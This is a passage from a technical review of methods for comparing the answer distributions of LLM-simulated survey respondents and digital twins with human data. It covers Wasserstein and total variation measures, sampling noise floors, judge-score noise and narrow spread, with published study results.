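About two-thirds of the narrow model's error comes from its width, while all of the three-answer model's error comes from its shape. *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation* (2026) splits error in the same way to evaluate models.

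The formula multiplies the shape part by the model's SD, so when a model's answers vary very little, a small shape error is no evidence that the shape is right. For example, a model that always answers 3 has no shape error, but only because its SD is zero.

The ends of a scale cause another problem. People who already answer 5 can't move any higher, so raising the average also changes the shape of the distribution. This is why most of the lopsided model's error counts as error in shape, even though its average is too high.

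Ahn and colleagues allowed for this when they compared skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, across 133 survey questions. They shifted and narrowed the human answers to each question to match the model's mean and spread, then rounded them and cut them off at the ends of the scale. The skewness of the altered answers correlated at 0.75 with that of the originals, compared with 0.40 for the model's own answers. The narrow spread and the limits of the scale can therefore explain only part of the error in shape.

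*Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (Resin, Wolffram and colleagues, 2024) splits the ordinary Wasserstein distance into shift and dispersion, without a separate part for shape. The method compares the model's central intervals with the human ones, such as the ranges that contain the middle 20% or 50% of answers. If the model's interval is shorter, the difference counts as too little dispersion, and if it is longer, as too much. Any further difference in position counts as a shift up or down.

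This method detects the problem with the three-answer model. The middle 35% of the model's answers are all 3s, while the middle 35% of people's answers range from 2 to 4. When the interval includes slightly more of the answers, the model's covers the full scale before the human one does. Of the model's total distance of 0.20, 0.15 comes from too little dispersion and 0.05 from too much. The two errors cancel out in the SD ratio because the SD gives more weight to answers far from the mean.

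### Mean and dispersion in operations experiments

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, made a simpler diagnosis using nine published experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock, bidding and forecasting. They gave 11 models the same tasks as the human participants and measured the Wasserstein distance between their decisions. To find the source of the errors, they compared two figures:

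mean mismatch = |model mean − human mean|

dispersion mismatch = |model SD − human SD|

For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the stronger models, dispersion mismatch accounted for over 70% of the Wasserstein distance in four of the nine experiments. Errors in the average mattered more in two, and the other three had mixed results.

In one of the four experiments, participants chose how much stock to order before they knew the demand, which was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. They bought each unit for 3 francs, sold it for 12 and threw away what was left. The order with the highest expected profit is 225 units, but people tend to order less. GPT-4 also ordered less, with an average of 184, so it reproduced the effect the experiment was designed to test. But the Wasserstein distance between its orders and the human orders was 85 units. Human orders covered a wide range, while the models'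 orders clustered on a few values. A planner who relied on the simulation would get the direction of the bias right but badly underestimate how much orders vary.

The percentages are only a rough guide, because mean mismatch and dispersion mismatch don't generally add up to the Wasserstein distance. They also leave out differences in shape. The three-answer model has no mismatch in mean or dispersion, but its Wasserstein distance is 0.20.

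### Answers that disappear

The distance between two distributions can be small even when one of them omits a minority view entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70% of a group choose the first answer to a question, 20% the second and 10% the third, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model predicts that nobody chooses the third answer.

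The table compares this model with one that makes an error of the same size but keeps every answer:

| Predicted shares | Total variation distance | Brier score | JS divergence | KL divergence from people to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.06 | Infinite |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Total variation distance and the Brier score are the same for both predictions. JS divergence is almost six times as large when an answer is missing, but 0.06 still looks like a good result. KL divergence is infinite when an answer is missing, but it would also be infinite if only one person in a thousand had chosen that answer.

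A more informative measure adds up the human shares of the answers that the model never gives. The total is 10% in this example, 20% for the three-answer model and 60% for the narrow model. Total variation distance is never smaller than this total, so a distance of 0.1 means that the model leaves out the answers of at most 10% of people, but it doesn't show whether the model leaves out any.

Omitting an answer that even 10% of people give can be a serious loss if those people have something in common. It might be the majority view in a small religious group, so evaluators should check for missing answers within groups as well as overall. They should also count answers that the model gives far too rarely, since a probability of 0.001 is hardly better than zero for a view that 10% of people hold. If they estimate the shares by sampling, they need enough draws, because an answer that the model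 gives 10% of the time will be absent from about one in eight sets of 20 draws.

### Which measures to report together

For an ordered scale, such as agreement from 1 to 5, evaluators should report both means, the SD ratio, the Wasserstein distance divided by the length of the scale, and the share of people whose answers the model never gives. The SD ratio shows whether the model's answers are spread too narrowly or too widely, the Wasserstein distance detects errors in shape, and the last measure shows how many people's answers are missing, which the other two can fail to reveal. "Don't know" answers and refusals need a separate comparison.

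The mean, SD and Wasserstein distance are meaningless for unordered options, such as parties or religions. Total variation distance is the easiest measure to interpret, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses it for these questions. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) instead uses JS distance, which is more sensitive to missing answers. Either should appear with the entropy of both distributions and the share of missing answers. Comparing the entropies shows whether the model concentrates its answers too much or spreads them too evenly.

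Measures that compare answers one by one work badly for continuous scores, such as prices or order quantities. If everyone orders 100 units and the model always orders 101, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance is only 1 unit. Grouping the values into ranges helps, but then the result depends on where the ranges begin and end. Better measures are the difference in means, the SD ratio and the split of the squared 2-Wasserstein distance. Evaluators can check the tails by calculating the share of the model's values below the 5th percentile of human values and the share above the 95th. Each share should be about 5% if the model's tails are right.

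Two distributions can rank answers in the same order of popularity but give them different shares, so comparing rankings can't replace any of these measures. For example, shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 produce the same ranking as 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but the total variation distance between them is 0.30. *RADIUS* (2026), a set of measures for simulated surveys, scores ranking and distribution separately. In its tests, models generally matched the ranking more easily than the distribution.

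A score that combines several measures is hard to interpret. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* averages the Wasserstein distance, calculated without refusals, and the JS distance, calculated with them. If the average rises, the model's opinions may have moved away from people's, or the model may have refused more often. The study also reports the two distances separately, so readers can tell which happened.

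A combined score can also improve while one error replaces another. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) asked models for a whole distribution of answers instead of one answer at a time. Overall fidelity rose in all three model families. But GLM-5.2's SD ratio went from 0.46 to 1.26, so its answers went from less than half as spread out as people's to about a quarter more spread out. A developer who saw only the overall score might keep trying to widen the model's answers when they needed narrowing.

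## Separating lost spread from measurement noise

Evaluators usually work from samples, and two samples from the same distribution nearly always differ, so even a perfect match will usually show a total variation distance above zero. Suppose people give five answers equally often and a model draws from exactly those shares. The distance between the model's sampled shares and the true shares will average about 0.11 after 50 draws and 0.025 after 1,000. The sampling floor is the average distance that a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

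For n draws, a good approximation is:

sampling floor ≈ 0.4 × Σ √(p(1 − p) / n)

Halving the floor therefore takes four times as many draws. If the human shares also come from a sample, of m people, then 1/n in the formula becomes 1/n + 1/m. For five equally common answers, this gives:

| Source of the human shares | 50 draws | 100 draws | 250 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
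| 100 people | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 20 people | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

With only 20 people to compare against, extra draws from the model hardly help.

Excess distance is the measured distance minus the floor. Suppose one model has a distance of 0.15 after 50 draws and another has 0.10 after 1,000, both against exact human shares. The first looks worse, but its excess distance is 0.04, compared with 0.075 for the second.

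Subtracting the noise floor overcorrects when the real mismatch is large. The narrow model in the opening table is 0.60 from the human shares. With 50 draws, its measured distance would average 0.633, so noise adds only 0.033. Subtracting the floor of 0.107 would leave 0.526, which is too low. Evaluators should therefore report the measured distance and the floor as well as the excess. Squared differences avoid the problem because noise in the model's draws adds (1 − Σ q²) / n to their sum on average, however large the mismatch is.

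*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) divides a sampler's error into a part that shrinks with the square root of the number of draws and a part that more draws don't reduce. This suggests a simple check when the human shares are well known. If quadrupling the draws halves the distance between the model's shares and the human shares, most of that distance was noise. If the distance barely changes, the mismatch is real.

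### Three corrections

A permutation baseline estimates the noise floor without a formula, which is useful for measures like the Wasserstein distance. The evaluator pools the human and model answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the distance between the groups. Any distance must come from chance, because the groups no longer correspond to people and model. The evaluator repeats this many times and subtracts the average from the distance between the actual human and model answers.

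A second baseline uses human data alone. The evaluator splits the respondents into two random halves, measures how far apart the halves are, and repeats the split many times. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* to interpret rank correlations. They simulated Baltimore-area residents with GPT-4.1 and predicted the results of 22 survey questions before anyone had answered them. The model's ranking of the questions by variance correlated at 0.31 with the real ranking, while two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.92, so survey noise can't explain the model's poor result. When the questions were ranked by how much they divide conservatives from liberals, the model's correlation was only 0.08, but the human halves correlated at just 0.35, so even a perfect model would have scored poorly.

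A split-half baseline can be too lenient because each half is noisier than the full sample. Two halves of a 200-person survey differ by about 1.4 times as much as two full samples of 200. *Plausible but Not Valid* had a similar mismatch in sample size, with 53 people in its held-out human group and 100 simulated respondents per model. It added a fairer comparison by scoring the real answers of the 100 people the model had simulated.

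The third correction, the bootstrap, measures uncertainty by resampling both the human and the model answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used it to compare prompts in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*. In each round, they drew a new human sample from the real answers, with replacement, so that some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. They did the same with the model's answers under each prompt and recalculated every distance. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gave an interval. Each round used one human sample for all the prompts, so chance variation in that sample largely cancelled out when they compared prompts.

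Resampling adds a second round of sampling noise to the first rather than removing the noise floor, so the average resampled distance tends to be larger than the measured one. Chapala and colleagues therefore took their main estimates from the original answers and used the bootstrap only for intervals and significance tests.

### Testing models on known distributions

Human data leave some doubt about the right answer. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) removes most of that doubt by asking models to sample from processes that a computer can simulate. Its 448 tasks cover 40 standard probability distributions. Some tasks name the distribution, while others describe a situation and ask for one possible outcome. For example, an engineer inspects six components that each have a small chance of failing, and the model gives a possible number of failures. The rest include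 short computer programs, mixtures of two distributions, shuffled lists and events such as which of several servers replies first.

Each model answered every task 100 times in separate requests, at a temperature of 1. The researchers compared these answers with 10,000 draws from the true process, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least that large. A model passed a task unless the probability was below 0.0001. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed with different numbers of draws:

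| Model | 2 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 94.9 | 77.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 97.1 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.8 | 68.5 | 21.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 63.0 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8 | 33.8 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary random number generator | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave plausible individual answers but rarely gave a plausible set of 100. It passed 9.6% of the tasks with concentrated distributions and 0.5% of those with widely spread ones, as we would expect from a model that keeps answering near the most likely value. General ability did not predict the ranking, since Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, passed 17.7% and beat GPT-5.4. All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier.

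The pass mark is lenient. With 100 draws, a model fails only if its cumulative share is off by more than about 22 percentage points at any answer. The three-answer model from the comparison of measures, which never answers 2 or 4, is off by at most 7.5 points and would normally pass. With 20 draws, the limit is roughly 50 points, so even the narrow model, whose true gap is 30 points, would pass. A non-significant result may therefore mean only that there were too few draws.

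Abaskohi and colleagues also report a Wasserstein distance corrected with a permutation baseline of 999 shuffles. They subtract the average shuffled distance and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances. A random number generator scores about −0.08, close to the ideal of zero, while most models score between 5 and 20, far beyond what chance would produce. Because the same mismatch gets a higher score with more draws, the score measures how clearly a mismatch stands out from noise rather than how large it is.

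Repeating the evaluation or drawing new reference samples barely changed the results. On two tasks, the probabilities that a small Llama model assigned to its possible answers closely matched how often it gave each one. Those probabilities were wrong, so sampling more answers would only have measured the error more precisely.

Changing the procedure helped more. Nemotron passed 5.2% of the text and code tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and 39.6% at 1.2. Asking it for ten values per request instead of one raised its pass rate by 17 points, to 52%. Letting models reason first added at most 3.5 points.

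### Scoring errors that look like spread

Sampling noise makes a good model look worse than it is. Scoring errors add variance, which can make a narrow model's spread look closer to the human spread. Suppose people's scores on a trait have an SD of 1.0, measured accurately, while the model's text has a true SD of 0.5. A second model, the judge, scores that text with random errors that have an SD of 0.6. Variances from independent sources add, so the observed SD is √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.78. The model appears to preserve 78% of the human spread when it preserves only 50%.

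An error of that size is realistic. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Repeated scores of the same answer had an SD of about 0.60 points, and this noise made up 44.7% of the total variance. Scoring the human text with the same judge doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example, the judge's noise would raise the human SD to 1.17, and the ratio would be 0.67, still well above 0.5.

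Scoring every text twice is enough to correct for random errors. The difference between the two scores contains only error, and its variance is twice the error variance. In the example, the difference has a variance of 0.72, so the error variance is 0.36. Subtracting this from the observed variance of 0.61 leaves 0.25, and the square root is the true SD of 0.5. Averaging repeated scores also reduces the error, but with four scores per text the SD would still be 0.58.

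This correction catches only errors that change between runs. At a temperature of zero, a judge may give the same wrong score every time, and the estimated error would be zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested 11 judges on student essays, found that sampling temperature accounted for 38–100% of the variance between repeated scores. Each judge was consistently wrong in its own direction, so more repeats only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeats with one prompt also miss the effect of the scoring instructions' wording.

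Evaluators can estimate part of that effect by changing the instructions slightly. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, added typos, line breaks and synonyms, and estimated how much of the variance in scores reflected real differences in quality. They regard 70% as acceptable, following a convention in psychological testing. That standard is too low for measuring spread, because when the other 30% of the variance is error, the SD of the raw scores is about 20% too large.

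A judge can also make spread look too small, for example by using only the top three points of a five-point scale. Detecting such errors requires human scores. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) used models to classify expressions of solidarity with migrants. The best models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, yet their uncorrected labels overstated solidarity based on group membership. Human coders found more solidarity based on compassion.

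The researchers corrected the totals by combining the judge model's labels with a smaller set of human labels. The simplest version of this method measures the judge's error on the texts people labeled and subtracts it from the judge's total. Suppose the judge puts 40% of all texts in a category. In a random sample that people also labeled, the judge puts 42% in that category and people put 30%. The judge is 12 points too high in the sample, so the corrected total is 28%. Repeating this for every category corrects the whole distribution.

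### How much the setup matters

The choice of model, temperature and prompt adds uncertainty that no formula covers. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured it by simulating the same 85 people in 252 ways. The setups combined nine models, several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, three amounts of information about each person and three ways of dividing the questionnaire into prompts. The people had filled in two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and one on gut feelings about African Americans and European Americans.

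Cummins split the human sample in half 2,000 times for comparison. The table gives average Wasserstein distances, as a share of the scale's length, with the middle 95% of results in brackets:

| Scale | Between human halves | Between people and simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 (0.02–0.09) | 0.19 (0.04–0.36) |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01–0.05) | 0.07 (0.03–0.12) |

On the first scale, a researcher could report either a match as good as a second human sample or a distance nine times as large, depending on the setup. Few people would choose some of these setups for measuring spread. With a temperature of zero and no information about the respondent, some models gave everyone the same score. But no setup was generally good, because how well a setup matched one scale's distribution was almost unrelated to how well it matched the other's (a correlation of 0.12).

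Trying many setups also makes it easy to find one that works by luck. Among the 85 people, the two scales correlated at 0.26. Cummins picked the setup that best reproduced the correlation in half of the sample, where it gave 0.169 and the human correlation was 0.165. In the other half, the same setup gave −0.02 and the human correlation was 0.357.

A larger sample made the choice of setup more dependable. Cummins reran part of a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues that tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce how Americans' characteristics and political views are related. Across 66 setups tested with 500 respondents, the match with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study. The setup that did best on half of these respondents scored 0.88 on that half and 0.80 on the other.

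### Small groups and related questions

Noise is worst in small groups, where simulated respondents would be most useful. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models with groups defined by country, sex, age and education, and excluded groups with fewer than ten people. For groups just above that limit, the 95% interval for the normalised Wasserstein distance was about 0.30 wide, compared with less than 0.05 for groups of over 300. They wanted to retrain models on the groups the models represented worst, so they ranked groups by the lower end of the interval to keep a few unusual respondents from putting a small group at the top of the list. The intervals are still somewhat too narrow because Czolgowski and Iyasele treated the model's 100 answers per group as exact.

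Small samples also make groups look more distinctive than they are. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) used Pew surveys to study groups as small as 20 people. The average distance between a racial group's answers and those of the whole population was 0.08. By the formula above, 20 people drawn at random from the whole population would differ from it by about twice that on a five-option question, just by chance.

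Averaging over many groups doesn't remove the floor, because it biases every group's distance upward. If a perfect model is compared with 50 groups of 20 people, its average distance will still be about 0.18, with a misleadingly narrow interval. Evaluators need to subtract each group's floor before averaging. Combining the respondents into one large group reduces noise, but errors in different groups can then cancel out.

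A model's errors in different groups are also related. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the direction of a model's errors for one group with the direction of its errors for an unrelated characteristic, and found a median similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction. Testing 50 groups therefore provides much less evidence than 50 independent tests would.

The same applies to questions. If the errors on 20 questions correlate at 0.2, their average is only as precise as the average of about four independent questions. Adding respondents doesn't help, because they answer the same questions. Chapala and colleagues simulated 5,441 people and tested whether more neutral, third-person wording made answers more realistic. For the smallest of their three models, this wording reduced the average JS divergence over nine questions by 0.026. When they treated each question as one observation,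 the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 0.058 to an increase of 0.005, so the improvement may not hold for other questions.

### A protocol to fix in advance

Evaluators should write down their predictions, tests and pass marks before they see any results. Bafna and colleagues registered theirs before the survey began, which also meant the model could not have memorised the answers.

1. **Human data.** Name the population and the smallest group to report. Estimate human shares from the full dataset, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* does, even when simulating only some of the respondents.
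2. **Draws.** For a five-option question, plan about 250 draws for a floor of 0.05 and 1,000 for 0.025. If the human group is small, calculate the floor from both sample sizes first.
3. **Prompts.** Use several wordings and both option orders, and run each version at least twice. Report the spread within each version and the range of results across versions.
4. **Scoring.** If a judge scores free text, score everything twice, reword the instructions and have people code a random sample.
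5. **Baselines.** Include a uniform guess, the overall human distribution and a comparison between human halves. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models looked good on average quantities but matched the distribution less well than a simple baseline built from the overall human answers.
6. **Intervals.** Resample the people and the model's answers for claims about the questions tested. For claims about other questions, resample whole questions too, keeping related ones together.
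7. **Pass mark.** To claim that a model preserves spread, require the whole interval for the SD ratio to fall within a set range, such as 0.9 to 1.1. With 250 draws, 1,000 people and roughly bell-shaped answers, the ratio on one question is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so this claim needs more draws or many questions.
8. **Final test.** If the evaluator will choose among setups, choose on one half of the human data and report the result on the other.

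## Simulated respondents: how narrow their answers are and whether the right people differ

Most sets of simulated respondents whose spread researchers have measured would fail a test that requires an SD ratio between 0.9 and 1.1. Bisbee and colleagues reported the problem early, in a 2024 paper on synthetic survey data. Researchers have since tried to fix it by giving the model much more information about each person. The most detailed version is the digital twin, a persona built from extensive data about one real person to predict that person's answers. Because each twin has a known human counterpart, evaluators can check whether twins vary as much as people do and whether the right twins give the high and low answers.

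### The digital-twin megastudy

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans answered more than 500 questions on their background, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's full set of answers in the prompt. The researchers then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The researchers put the same questions to the twins.

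The twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes. On 140 of these, the difference was statistically significant even after a strict correction for multiple tests. The twins' averages also differed significantly from the people's on 105 outcomes. When questions had correct answers, the twins tended to get them all right, so the human spread in knowledge disappeared.

To find out how much the personal data helped, Peng and colleagues compared the full twins with simpler versions. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average miss as a share of the scale, and the correlation is across people, averaged over outcomes:

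| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the matching person |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins explain about 4% of the differences between people on a typical outcome. The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question. The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation but left accuracy almost unchanged. On a measure of how little control people felt they had, the twins became much better at sorting people from low to high, with the correlation rising from 0.11 to 0.56, but got only slightly closer to people's actual answers, with accuracy rising from 0.892 to 0.907.

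The full twins' answers were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without personal information (17.5% of the scale away) than to those of the real people (25.2% away). The second figure slightly overstates the twins' error, since people don't always repeat their own answers and even a perfect twin would miss by some distance. Still, the comparison fits the narrow spread, because the personal data moved each twin in roughly the right direction but not far enough.

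### Persona formats and models

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, compared 13 ways of building twins, using 123 questions from the original Twin-2K-500 survey. The median SD ratio was below 1 for all 13, but it ranged from 0.49 to 0.95. These are nine of them, at a temperature of zero unless the table gives another:

| Persona | Model | Median SD ratio | Questions on which twins varied less |
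|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers as text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 83% |
| Full answers as structured data | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Full answers as text, temperature 0.7 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.79 | 92% |
| Full answers as text | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 93% |
| Full answers, after fine-tuning | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.76 | 93% |
| Short summary | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.68 | 89% |
| Full answers as text, reasoning first | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.64 | 81% |
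| Full answers as structured data | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.63 | 84% |
| 14 demographic facts | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.49 | 99% |

With only demographic facts, the twins had about half the human spread. Many people share the same few facts, so little in the prompt would make the model's answers differ. Adding full survey answers widened the spread, but so did changing the model. Given the same text, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a median ratio of 0.95 and GPT-4.1-mini produced 0.76. Raising the temperature to 0.7 added only 0.03 to the ratio.

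Answers can be too narrow on some questions and too varied on others, which a median doesn't show. One GPT-4.1 setup, which used an OpenAI feature for structured output, had a median ratio of 0.49, but its answers varied at least as much as people's on almost a third of the questions. Fan and colleagues also tested tastes by having GPT-4.1-mini predict how 500 users of a film site would rate 250 films, based on their ratings of other films. The median ratio was 0.69, and the simulated ratings were too narrow for 98% of the films.

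Simulated respondents also vary too little when they are used to predict change. In a 2026 study of how personality scores shifted after simulated life events, the size of the change varied across personas by a median of 0.19 scale units, against a human benchmark of 0.5 to 0.8, so the personas reacted far more uniformly than people do. Missing measurement error may explain part of that gap. If people's scores have an SD of 0.7 and a repeatability of 0.78, the differences between their scores on two questionnaires would have an SD of about 0.46 even if nobody's personality changed. A simulation without that error would look too narrow even if it got the real changes right.

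### Four datasets compared

Ahn and colleagues measured spread in four datasets, using predictions from models that other researchers had built:

| Dataset | Model | Questions | Median SD ratio | Questions on which the model varied less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-twin megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 | 95% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 | 84% |
| SocSci210, a set of social science experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, trained on human answers | 556 | 0.49 | 92% |
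| 2016 US election survey | GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 | 50% |

The SocSci210 median makes the model look better than it was because it leaves out the 28 questions, out of 556, on which the model gave every participant the same answer. But Ahn and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of zero, while its developers used 0.6, which would probably have produced somewhat more variety.

Fan and colleagues report a ratio of 0.76 for the same GPT-4.1-mini predictions used in the Twin-2K-500 row. The two ratios differ largely because Ahn and colleagues kept only 49 questions with ordered answers and fixed end points, leaving out others such as tests with correct answers. An SD ratio therefore describes a model on a particular set of questions, and two published ratios are comparable only if the questions are similar.

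These results are not fully independent. The megastudy recruited from the Twin-2K-500 participants, so much of the evidence on digital twins comes from one group of about 2,000 Americans. SocSci210 and the election survey have their own participants.

Making the answers wider would not be enough to match the human distributions. Ahn and colleagues split the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the model and human distributions into parts for centre, width and shape. Outside the election survey, width accounted for 26–37% of the distance on a typical question, and shape for 29–33%. Correcting only the width would therefore leave most of the distance, and it would increase the shape part, because the formula multiplies that part by the model's SD.

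### The election survey

GPT-3's median ratio of 0.99 in the election survey is based on just four questions, about patriotism, party, interest in politics and ideology. The model, which is much older than the others, gave answers that varied less than people's on two questions and more on the other two. The median is near 1 partly because these errors cancel out, which makes the model look more successful than it was. Its averages were off by 2 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, and shape accounted for a median of about 60% of the squared 2-Wasserstein distance.

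GPT-3 was also better than the other models at predicting how people differed, but only on some questions. Its predictions explained 21% of the differences between people on ideology and 19% on party, but only 5% on political interest and 0.05% on patriotism. Party and ideology are closely related to each other and to many demographic facts, so a model can often infer them.

The result may still reflect the type of model. GPT-3 came out before developers routinely trained models to be assistants, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models give more varied answers. But the survey had four questions on closely related subjects, so it can't show whether the model, the questions or luck produced the wide spread of answers.

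### What is stable in a person's answer

The correlation between twins and people could be low because the model lacks information about the person, or because the person's answer is partly random, in which case no model could predict it. Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into parts to separate these two causes.

Suppose the average answer to a question about support for a policy is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and one person answers 85. This person's deviation from the average (the item mean) is 25 points and has three parts. The person might tend to answer 5 points above average on all questions, favour this policy by another 14 points, and have answered 6 points higher today than usual. The first two parts are stable and would show up again in a second survey, but the third is noise.

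Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to estimate the size of each part, because the same people answered the 49 questions twice. The last two columns show how much of each stable part a person's own earlier answers recover, and how much the GPT-4.1-mini twins recover:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by earlier answers | Recovered by twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency to answer high or low | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
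| Stable view on the particular question | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2% of the variance, the most any model could explain. The twins explained 5.3%, so about 59% of the variance they missed was stable and could in principle be predicted. Most of that stable variance was specific to the question, such as how much more someone likes a particular policy, product or gamble than their general habits would suggest.

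Earlier answers recover only 58% of the question-specific part because they also contain noise. Noise that changes from one question to the next makes up 37.5 of the 38.8 points, so the signal's share of an earlier answer is about 54.8 / (54.8 + 37.5), or 59%, close to the measured 58%.

"Stable" here means stable for about four weeks, so a worry that lasts two months counts as a lasting trait. People who remember their first answer may also repeat it, which would make their views look more stable than they are. In the megastudy, people answered only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume the same 61.2%, which implies that the GPT-4.1 twins recovered 9% of the question-specific part. If only 40% of the variance were stable, the twins would have recovered about 16%, which is still a small share.

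The twins' answers contain some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the megastudy twins to other people 10,000 times, the share of variance explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%. Other evaluators can easily run the same check. If shuffling the predictions barely changes the score, the score doesn't reflect information about individuals.

It also explains how two research groups could test twins from the same dataset and reach opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, found that their twins were almost as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Peng and colleagues found that the answers of twins built from the same data hardly distinguished one person from another. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the first test, the twins reached 89.0% of the accuracy of people's repeated answers, but predicting each question's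 mean answer for everyone reached 92.6%. Correlations across one person's answers to many questions can mislead in a similar way, because a model can score well just by predicting which questions get high answers from everybody.

### Why richer personas help so little

In the megastudy, the twins recovered 0.21 points of the variance for the question-specific part with an empty persona, 3.11 with fourteen demographic facts and 4.31 with the full survey of more than 500 answers. The demographic facts therefore recovered nearly three-quarters as much as the full survey. A summary of the person's psychological traits recovered 2.46 points, less than demographics alone. Changing the model to GPT-5, DeepSeek or one of two Gemini models did not help either.

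The personas help when they contain something close to the question. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the GPT-4.1-mini twins recovered 13.4 points of the variance in question-specific views. When the same people estimated how much of the public supported each policy, the figure was 1.5 points. On the 29 remaining questions it was 0.4, although people's views on those questions were almost as stable. A political subject isn't enough by itself, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others in the megastudy, which used new questions.

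In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got much better results from a German household panel. They gave three open models up to 728 survey answers per person, along with 38 demographic facts, and tested them on 183 other questions. The best correlation with the matching person was 0.59, from Qwen 3, three times the megastudy's figure. When Qwen 3 had only basic demographics, the correlation was 0.30.

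The type of test probably explains much of the difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked their test questions at random from the same pool as the questions used to build the twins, and many were about work, income, housing and family. If a persona already includes several answers about somebody's job, another question about the job is easy to predict. The megastudy's questions were about new situations, which is closer to what a company does when it tests a product that doesn't exist yet.

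The model also fails to use some of the information it has. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model, ridge regression, on the survey records behind the personas. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, versus 5.3% for the twins, and 9.0% in the megastudy, versus 4.4%. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. But its results show that the records contain at least two or three times as much useful information as the twins extracted. The regression also fell far short of 61.2%, so better use of the same records may not be enough.

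### Wider answers from the wrong people

If narrow answers were the main problem, then widening them should produce better twins. Two research teams fine-tuned their models, which means they trained them further, on real people's survey answers. Ahn and colleagues compared each model's predictions before and after:

| | GPT-4.1, megastudy: before | After | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500: before | After |
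|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median SD ratio | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Question-specific signal recovered, in points of variance | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
| Correlation between model and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average gap between item means, on a 100-point scale | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

In the megastudy, fine-tuning raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level, enough for the median ratio to pass a test requiring at least 0.9. But the model's ability to predict who held which view fell by more than half. The twins' answers now varied about as much as people's do, but the wrong twins gave the high and low answers. The model's item means also became less accurate.

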